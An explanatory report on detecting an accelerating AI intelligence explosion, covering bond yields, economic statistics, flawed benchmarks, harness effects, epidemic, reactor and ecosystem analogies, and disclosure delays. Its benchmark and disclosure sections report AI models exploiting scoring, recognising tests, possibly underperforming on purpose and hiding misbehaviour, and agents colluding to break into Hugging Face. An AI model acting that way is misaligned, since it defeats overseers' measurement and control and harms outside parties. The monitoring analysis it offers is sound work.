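| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion would therefore add less than a percentage point to the 30-year yield. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move the yield that much.

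Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support their theory with evidence that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. In early 2023 they concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds have since risen, from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5 per cent in 2025, but most of the rise came in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, whereas growing expectations of explosive growth or extinction should raise them.

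The theory may also be wrong about how some people behave. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. An investor who foresees an explosion in 15 years could lose money for a decade by betting against bonds, so even well-informed investors may not move the price. Conversely, heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if nobody expected an explosion. Most importantly for early warning, bond investors rarely know what is happening inside AI companies. A sharp rise in long-term real rates after a credible disclosure would show that investors took it seriously, but it wouldn't show whether they were right to do so.

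### Why national statistics would lag

Surveys of businesses show very little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

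An acceleration confined to software could go far before growth and productivity figures changed. If AI progress became ten times as fast over 18 months, statisticians would publish only about six quarterly growth figures, too few to establish a new productivity trend even if every business adopted each new model immediately. AI companies are also small relative to the economy. If their sales equalled 0.3 per cent of national output and doubled in a year, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to growth, which ordinary revisions to the data could hide.

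Economic statistics would barely capture some of the most important activity. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at its cost, so if AI agents did ten times as much research for half the money, measured investment in research would fall by half. Gross domestic product also leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, and experiments suggest that this gain from chatbots is substantially larger than chatbot companies' revenue.

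Better AI research may not lead to faster economic growth, even after a long delay. Trammell and Korinek review economic models of full automation and find that automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. Flat productivity is therefore evidence that AI has not transformed production, but it is very weak evidence about what is happening in AI laboratories.

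Economic effects should appear first in fields where computers can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to bring rapid advances in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, while messier fields move slowly. Output in the faster fields would be a better early indicator than national productivity, but it could also surge simply because developers had trained their models on more problems of that kind.

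## False alarms, flawed measures and signs that stay hidden

Economic data would probably respond late to an intelligence explosion, so observers have to rely on test scores and company figures, which respond sooner but are easier to distort. The table lists the main distortions, most of which can either raise a false alarm or hide a real acceleration.

| Source of error | False alarm | Missed alarm |
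|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Incomplete answers pass | Correct answers fail |
| Leaked test material | Models remember answers | Old scores are too high, so later gains look small |
| Test set-up | A better set-up arrives along with a new model | A poor set-up hides what a model can do |
| Exploited scoring | Testers count a trick as a success | Testers count it as a failure, though the model could have done the task |
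| Narrow gains | People mistake progress on a few tasks for general progress | Progress happens where nobody tests for it |
| Incentives | Companies exaggerate | Companies play progress down |
| Unreleased models | Several internal steps look like one jump | Outsiders see nothing until release |

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could fix problems in real software. OpenAI created it by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then keeping 500. A fix counts only if it passes automatic tests that the model cannot see. By February 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

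OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected working fixes because they lacked a detail that was not in the instructions, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

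That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved all the remaining problems would score about 84 per cent, so a best score of 80.9 per cent was already close to the limit. The slowdown was therefore very weak evidence that AI coding ability had plateaued.

Leaked material, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software in question. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem after seeing only its ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how many points this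 added.

A fixed set of faulty problems affects every model's score, but leaks can get worse from one generation of models to the next as copies and discussions of a popular benchmark spread online. Scores may then keep rising even if the models' underlying ability does not.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it withdraws the advice to switch. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249.

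A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers found only 482 to be sound. The best model must therefore have passed at least 105 faulty tasks, or 56 by the lower count. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer, although OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro. The models almost certainly improved a great deal in those eight months, but the benchmark does not reliably measure how much.

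### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules for themselves. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score on the same games depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

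| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each move and its oldest moves once the history grew too long. It scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI changed those two settings to match its own products. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its finding.

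OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared this with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. That comparison makes Astra look almost 13 times as good. The ratio is 8 when both models use the standard harness and about 2.6 when both use the better settings. The 2.6 figure is rough because Sol's 38.3 per cent comes from the public games and Astra's score does not.

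An observer looking for a break in a trend should use the same harness throughout. But a company automating its research will give a model the best set-up it can, so the higher score is a better guide to what the model could do at such a company. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

### When a model exploits the scoring

METR's usual method of estimating time horizons failed for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the model exploited the scoring more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

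| How METR treated these attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours depends entirely on a scoring rule. It amounts to more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

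METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Counting the attempts as failures may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do, and leaving them out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a sensible judgement about one model, but it would be a poor way to detect an explosion, because an ambiguous result interpreted using the old trend cannot show that the trend has broken.

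### Progress that stays narrow

A sound test can still mislead people about how well AI does research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models have low pass rates on complex debugging. A chart of the optimisation results alone would suggest that AI had overtaken human researchers.

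Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models is another example, because the agents' success did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Observers should therefore check whether a gain on a research benchmark also appears in large training runs and in tasks that nobody optimised for.

Narrow progress can be enough to speed up the feedback loop, so it is not always a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a system focused on benchmarks might happen to discover a much better way for models to learn, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

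### When people act on an indicator

An indicator often becomes less reliable once money or rules depend on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, AI's share of a company's code is a fair sign of how useful AI is if engineers use it only where it saves time. If investors start to reward a high share, managers may tell staff to use AI even for changes that are quicker to make by hand, and the share then rises without research getting any faster. If a regulator instead imposes strict rules at 90 per cent, the company could report 89 per cent by counting every file a person has touched as human work.

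Even an ordinary management target can cast doubt on a measure. For example, He and colleagues had to check that developers were not splitting up their work to meet a target for pull requests. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because once a test becomes popular, AI developers have a reason to train on tasks that resemble it. Scores can then rise faster than ability on other tasks.

Companies that want investors, customers and recruits have an incentive to overstate how much of their research AI does. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to volunteer strong test results and perhaps leave out weak ones. A finding that people working with AI do much better than AI alone could also be unwelcome because it would undermine the marketing of autonomous agents.

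AI developers have equally good reasons to understate AI's role in research. Proof that AI does better research without people could alarm the public about jobs or an intelligence explosion, lead to regulation, or push rivals to move faster. Individual researchers may also try to protect their reputations by playing down AI's role in important decisions.

Observers can account for these conflicting incentives by giving more weight to statements that go against the company's interest with the audience it is addressing. A company is more credible when it tells investors that automation is going slowly than when it boasts of fast progress, and more credible when it tells a regulator that progress is accelerating rapidly than when it denies this.

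### Alarms that never go off

A test that models have mastered cannot detect further progress. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of effort, so even a much better successor could gain only about three points on its weakest result. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. On a chart, scores that flatten for this reason would look the same as a real halt in progress.

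Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chan and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly do so, which could make the results of tests for misaligned behaviour too reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. More speculatively, a model might deliberately underperform on a test of research ability if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

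Good behaviour is harder to interpret if models can learn to hide misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they behave better or just hide their misbehaviour requires access to a company's internal systems.

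Unreleased models are a more immediate problem. CSET warns that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside them. Public evidence may also become less useful as progress speeds up. If a company releases a model every six months but develops a new generation every three months, outsiders see every second generation. If AI cuts the development time to one month and the release schedule stays the same, they see only every sixth.

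Some progress may go unnoticed because nobody measures it. According to Chan and colleagues, existing tests of AI research mostly cover software engineering and largely neglect generating research ideas and deciding which to pursue. In the AI Futures Project's model, better research taste could sustain an acceleration on fixed compute. The most important improvement might therefore be one that current tests barely measure.

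### Forecasts that were too low

Several recent forecasts have underestimated progress on benchmarks. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to need more moves than people even when it could solve the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra also passed a 2028 forecast two years early on tasks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning.

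These are only a few cases, and surprises attract more attention than accurate forecasts. Still, the cases are a good reason to be wary of confident claims that AI will not master a particular test soon.

Forecasts that turn out too low are weak evidence of acceleration. If time horizons double every four months but forecasters expect them to double every seven, the forecasts will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and nearly 6 after two, even though the doubling time stays the same.

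It is too early to say whether forecasts of acceleration itself were too cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent.

### Checks that help

The best protection against leaks is to test models on tasks that developers have never seen. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, although this is expensive. Testers can also compare scores on public and private task sets of equal difficulty. If scores rise only on the public set, the likely cause is leaks or training for the test. Testers also need to replace private tasks regularly, because each use is another chance for them to leak.

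Several measures are better than one if they can fail in different ways. The tasks and tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both came from the history of software projects, so the two benchmarks shared many of the same faults, and agreement between them would have proved little. A capability score, the compute needed for a fixed result and a randomised trial inside a company have much less in common. If all three showed faster progress at about the same time, a fault in any one of them could not explain the agreement.

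Auditors need raw data as well as final scores. METR could calculate three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had a record of every attempt, and OpenAI's engineers found faulty tasks by reading the tests. Auditors also need to be free to publish what they find. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating this kind of evaluation as formal oversight.

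Finally, before testers see a new model's results, they should choose the harness, the success rate, how to treat results that exploit the scoring, and how large a change would count as a break. If a rule no longer works, as was arguably the case with ARC Prize's standard harness for OpenAI's models, they will have to replace it. They can then score several old and new models under both rules, so that nobody mistakes the change of method for a change in AI.

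## Early warning in epidemics, reactors and ecosystems

No intelligence explosion has happened, so nobody can check its warning signs against a past case. Epidemiologists, nuclear physicists and ecologists also watch for processes that run away once they pass a threshold, but they have had real cases to learn from.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Epidemiologists write R₀ for its value when nobody is immune and Rₜ for its value at a particular time.

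Epidemiologists have to infer the effective reproductive number, Rₜ, from case counts. In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) recommend dividing today's new infections by earlier infections, weighted by how infectious those people are now. Suppose everyone passes a virus on exactly five days after catching it. If 100 people caught it five days ago and 150 catch it today, Rₜ is 1.5.

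Early in an epidemic, R₀ can be calculated from the growth rate of cases:

R₀ = 1 + rV + f(1 − f)(rV)²

Here r is the daily growth rate, V is the average time between one infection and the next in a chain, and f is the share of that time before the person becomes infectious. Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, applied the formula to confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States up to 24 March 2020. Cases were growing at a rate of 0.275 a day, doubling every two and a half days. With V at 6.5 days, they estimated R₀ at 3.45. If V were 8 days, the same growth would give about 4.2. Rising cases show that R₀ is above 1, but estimating how far above requires knowing V.

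The calculation works even if most infections go undetected, as long as the share detected stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people catch a virus in each of two weeks, and testing finds 10 per cent in the first week and 20 per cent in the second. Reported cases double although the epidemic isn't growing. In Pitzer and colleagues' simulations, a sudden change in who qualified for a test could temporarily bias estimates of Rₜ by a factor of up to two. A change in the share of tests that come back positive can reveal the problem, but that share also changes when laboratories run more tests. Changes in reporting delays are harder to spot, because they distort the estimates while the share of positive tests stays roughly constant.

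American testing in early 2020 had a more basic flaw. At first, people could get a test only if they had travelled to certain countries or met someone known to be infected, so testing was likely to miss infections from unknown sources. Infections also went undetected in Britain. The country's public inquiry concluded that the attempt to contain the virus had already failed by 12 March 2020. Pym (2025) reports for the BBC that the government's scientific advisers did not call for a new approach because they had not realised how far the virus had spread.

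Delays distort the data further. Pitzer and colleagues' simulations assume an average of 6.6 days between a person becoming infectious and the report of a test result. At the American growth rate, daily infections would grow sixfold in that time. The latest counts are also too low because many recent infections have not yet been recorded, so an epidemic can appear to be slowing when it isn't. In a simulation in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to 2 reduced total cases by 80 per cent.

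Both problems have clear counterparts in AI. Outsiders test a model after its developer has already used it internally, and METR's estimate of the doubling time changed when METR changed its tasks. It would also be useful to count AI agents' attempts as well as their successes, as epidemiologists count tests as well as cases. If a company announced that its AI agents had made twice as many discoveries as the year before, observers would need to know whether the agents had also made twice as many attempts.

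The epidemic threshold applies less well to AI. A reproduction number above 1 produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time, whereas a feedback total above 1 in growth models of AI research makes the doubling time shrink. Epidemiologists can therefore raise the alarm when cases grow at a steady exponential rate, but such growth is normal for AI, so observers of AI have to detect a change in the growth rate. That takes much more data, and they have only a few leading models a year to measure, while epidemiologists may have thousands of cases.

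### How Fermi's team predicted a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, sustains itself if k is exactly 1, which is called the critical point, and grows if k is above 1.

In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago, layer by layer, to produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction. They could measure how close it was to the critical point because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously. Each of these starts a chain whose length depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, which is 1 at the critical point. If k is 0.9, the chain averages 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 neutrons in total. The general formula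 is 1/(1 − k), so a k of 0.99 gives 100 neutrons and a k of 0.999 gives 1,000. The neutron count rises steeply near the critical point, but its inverse falls towards zero, which makes it much easier to predict when the pile will become critical.

Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile and measured its radioactivity in the morning. The reading would rise as the pile got bigger even if k stayed the same, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. The table shows some of the results from Fermi (1952), *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*. The last column shows where the ratio would reach zero on a straight line through that row and the one above it.

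| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius² ÷ reading | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

The early predictions of the critical layer are too low, which is the safe direction for an error, and the predictions converge on layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical point. The team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, well before reaching that layer. They stopped at layer 57, and with all the cadmium removed, the neutron multiplication factor k was about 1.0006.

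*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the superintelligence-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics, which is only part of the explanation. The team knew from theory which quantity would reach zero, but they needed the nightly readings to find out when. Fermi concluded in his report that tests on smaller piles had probably underestimated the multiplication factor by 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the margin by which the finished pile exceeded 1.

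A similar plot could be made for AI using Cunningham and colleagues' growth model. In that model, if human research effort grows at a constant rate, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to 1/(1 − the feedback total), just as the neutron count is proportional to 1/(1 − k). Observers could divide the growth rate of human research effort by the growth rate of efficiency and check whether the ratio is falling towards zero. If efficiency went from doubling as fast as human effort to doubling twice as fast, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5.

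The data for such a plot are far worse than Fermi's because published estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Even if research effort triples every year, progress would take about a year or longer to settle at a new rate after each change in feedback, while Fermi could take a reading every morning. His team could also hold k steady by pausing construction, because the number of neutrons in the pile had almost no effect on it. In AI research, the feedback may get stronger or weaker as the systems improve, so it may change before anyone can measure it.

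### The neutrons that arrive late

A chain reaction with k just above 1 would be almost impossible to control if every neutron appeared immediately. Most neutrons do, and physicists call these "prompt". But when uranium-235 splits, 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come later, from the decay of the fragments, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, a chapter of a US Department of Energy handbook. The average delay is 12.5 seconds.

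Suppose, for illustration, that a prompt neutron takes a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. With k at 1.0006 and no delayed neutrons, the reaction would double every 0.12 seconds. Delayed neutrons raise the average time per generation to about 0.0065 × 12.5 = 0.08 seconds, so the reaction doubles every minute and a half. Fermi reported a doubling roughly every minute, slow enough to control the pile by moving a rod by hand.

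This protection disappears when k passes about 1.0065, because prompt neutrons alone can then sustain the reaction. Raising k by 0.7 per cent, to 1.0075, would make the reaction in the example grow over a thousand times as fast, doubling every 0.07 seconds and increasing more than 10,000-fold in a second.

AI research also has fast steps, such as changing the software tools around a model, and slow ones, such as training a new model. While the feedback depends on new models, training limits its speed. If the fast changes could sustain the feedback without retraining, progress might become much faster after only a small rise in feedback strength. Ord doubts that such changes can go far on their own, so this outcome is worth watching for but not likely. An early sign would be repeated large gains in research ability between training runs.

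### Yudkowsky's comparison

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to Fermi's nuclear pile in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Adding a little more uranium can raise k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, and a reaction that would have levelled off then keeps growing. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that the comparison is only about how suddenly a single pile becomes reactive. People sometimes confuse this with the jump in explosive power from TNT to atomic bombs.

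Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Fissions are all alike, but a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He suggested looking at many improvements together and asking for the AI's "average neutron multiplication factor". Commenters on the essay objected that Fermi had a precise model predicting what would happen at a particular layer, and Yudkowsky had no such model.

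The objection was fair in 2008 and is only partly out of date. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the main issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Growth models now express these returns as an elasticity, which defines the multiplication factor, but estimates of its value are still too rough to predict a critical point.

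### Why some systems slow down before they tip

A clear lake can absorb pollution for years and then suddenly turn murky. Ecologists call such a shift a critical transition. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, explains why many systems show similar symptoms beforehand.

A ball in a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a small push. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, until a small push sends it over the edge. Ecologists call this slower recovery "critical slowing down". They can rarely disturb a whole lake to see how it recovers, but weather and other shocks disturb it all the time. When shocks fade slowly, their effects pile up, so measurements vary more widely. Each measurement is also more like the one before, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation.

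If a share *a* of each shock remains at the next measurement, and the random shocks have variance *s*², the variance of the measurements is:

variance = s² / (1 − a²)

Raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large, and raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the variance about 38 times as large. Fermi's pile slowed down in much the same way, taking hours to respond when a control strip was a centimetre from its critical position.

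One analysis that Scheffer and colleagues cite found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. The variance of electrical signals in the brain can also rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports the best field test, in which researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after the change had begun.

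### Transitions without a usable warning

Researchers often test these signals on past collapses, which can make them look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated 1,000 populations in conditions that never got worse, so no tipping point was approaching. By chance, 266 of them collapsed. Many of these showed rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand, because a run of bad luck pushes a population steadily away from its normal size. A researcher who studied only the collapses would have counted those rises as successful warnings.

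The fallacy in the title is confusing how often a collapse follows a signal with how often a signal precedes a collapse. Suppose one lake in 100 is about to tip, and a signal appears in 80 per cent of such lakes but also in 10 per cent of healthy ones. Then fewer than 8 per cent of the lakes with the signal are about to tip. In Boettiger and Hastings's simulations, a stricter method that looks for the specific pattern of an approaching tipping point gave no false alarms. They recommend experiments with repeated trials, which avoid the selection problem.

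A collapse can also come without warning. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a rare extreme event or a sudden, permanent change in outside conditions can tip a system that was not approaching its threshold. An unexpected breakthrough in training methods could have a similar effect on AI progress. Even when warning signals appear, they don't show when the change will happen.

Critical slowing down has no obvious counterpart in AI research, because AI progress has no stable state to return to after a shock. Measuring how quickly progress returns to its trend after a shock such as a chip shortage would not show whether an explosion is approaching. In the growth model with constant growth in human research effort, the speed of that return depends on how fast the effort grows, not on how close the feedback is to its threshold.

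Selection bias, however, applies directly to AI. Someone who looks back at a period of rapid AI progress will probably find indicators that rose just before it. To judge those indicators, they would also need to count the times the same indicators rose and no rapid progress followed.

### Systems that can react to a warning

Physicists could test smaller piles before building a large one, and ecologists can compare many lakes. Scheffer and colleagues warn that systems such as the climate give researchers few similar transitions to learn from. Observers of AI have even fewer, although they can measure the feedback repeatedly as models improve.

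Unlike neutrons or lakes, people can also change their behaviour in response to a warning. Scheffer and colleagues note that traders in financial markets who discover a predictable pattern soon eliminate it by profiting from it. An AI company might respond to a warning sign by hiding it or slowing down.

A warning is harder to evaluate once people react to it, even if the reaction helps. Pitzer and colleagues found that Rₜ had already fallen substantially in some American states before governments issued stay-at-home orders, perhaps because people had become more careful. If a company slowed its research after an alarm and no intelligence explosion followed, outsiders could not tell whether the alarm had been false or had helped prevent one.

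## How much warning the indicators could give

An alarm can be correct and still come too late to use. The usable warning is what is left of the run-up after three delays:

usable warning = (time from first sign to point of no return) − detection − disclosure − decision

The point of no return is the last moment when a response could still work. Detection is the time observers need to recognise the sign in their data. Disclosure is the time those data take to reach anyone outside the company, and decision is the time a government or company then takes to act.

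Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and it could come before anyone can show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Ord notes that if AI sped up research tenfold and no further, each year would still bring a decade's progress and many of the same dangers.

### A four-year run-up and a one-year run-up

Suppose the first sign is a real increase in the pace of progress, which public trend data take about 15 months to confirm. Suppose also that outsiders can test a model three months after its developer starts using it, and that governments need nine months to act. The nine months is a guess that falls between the time needed for an emergency order and the longer time needed for a new law.

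The table compares this with two better situations. In the first, companies measure their progress every month with a quarter of the scatter in public data, which cuts the time needed for detection to just under six months. They report the results within a month. In the second, governments have also agreed beforehand what they will do, so they can act within a month.

| Situation | Total delay | Usable warning, four-year run-up | Usable warning, one-year run-up |
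|---|---|---|---|
| Public trends only | 15 + 3 + 9 = 27 months | 21 months | −15 months |
| Monthly company data | 6 + 1 + 9 = 16 months | 32 months | −4 months |
| Monthly company data and a response agreed in advance | 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 months | 40 months | 4 months |

The warning becomes negative when the run-up is shorter than the total delay. With public data, a one-year run-up leaves no time even if observers recognise it instantly, because disclosure and decision together take a year. Better data alone doesn't leave any time in this case either. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare in advance because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, and the table supports their argument if the run-up is short.

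The 15 months apply to a sudden fall in the doubling time from seven months to four. A gradual fall would take longer to confirm. If confirmation took 30 months, the four-year case would still leave six months of usable warning.

### How long real breaks took to confirm

The acceleration of 2024 provides a rough check on the calculation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. METR suspected a speed-up in March 2025. Later that year, Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on the real data and found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below their twofold threshold, so the method would not have raised an alarm.

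Stronger evidence came in April 2026, two years after the earlier break date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found clear acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, a set of unusual coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. Several accelerating curves fitted about equally well, so even then Epoch could not say how quickly progress was speeding up.

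A more recent change in trend was published ten months after it began. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. It compared how much computing time each model and the best human expert needed on each task. Models' efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5 months). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

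The paper came out in October 2026. Its final scores, which do not account for how much compute a model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Someone tracking only those scores would have seen nothing unusual in the same experiments.

### Why small improvements give earlier warning

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out how quickly an ideal observer could distinguish an explosion from steady progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. The number of improvements the observer must see is approximately:

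n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here ℓ is how much the logarithm of the arrival rate rises after each improvement, and z is 1.64 if the observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of error in either direction. The next table applies the formula to the feedback strength in Chan and colleagues' example, with progress initially doubling about every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Months until the observer can tell | Months left before the model breaks down |
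|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles capability | 8 | 17 | 2 |
| Adds 10% | 29 | 11 | 6 |
| Adds 1% | 130 | 7 | 10 |

Outsiders mostly see a few large jumps, one for each released model, while a company sees the small gains that add up to them. This situation only loosely matches Li and colleagues' mathematical model, in which the observer sees every improvement immediately and knows exactly how fast improvements used to arrive. No company has such complete and exact records, and Li and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrations. Still, their model gives a second reason to expect that internal data could give warning many months earlier.

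The choice of baseline can add to the delay. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold for automated research that compares new models with a baseline trend in AI progress. Suppose the pace of progress rises by 50 per cent every year and the threshold is twice the baseline pace. Companies would cross the threshold after about 20 months if the baseline stayed fixed, but would never cross it if auditors updated the baseline every year to match the latest pace.

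### From an internal event to public knowledge

CSET reports that researchers at AI companies often start using new models before the public can, but it gives no typical interval. Cases from 2026 suggest the interval ranges from a month to more than three months. OpenAI was already restricting internal work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August and released it in September. One of the Anthropic models in METR's study finished training in July and was still unreleased when the evaluators examined the company's data in October.

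The interval between a system's development and its public release may grow. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Public testing also has gaps. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's time-horizon chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and METR did not publish its next capability update until 20 November.

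Information about a company's pace of research can take longer to come out than its models do. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, but it published its estimate 13 months later, on 5 November 2026. If a one-year run-up to an intelligence explosion had begun that October, it would have ended before the estimate was published.

Incidents can become public much faster when they harm someone outside the company, but an acceleration in research has no such victim to report it. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

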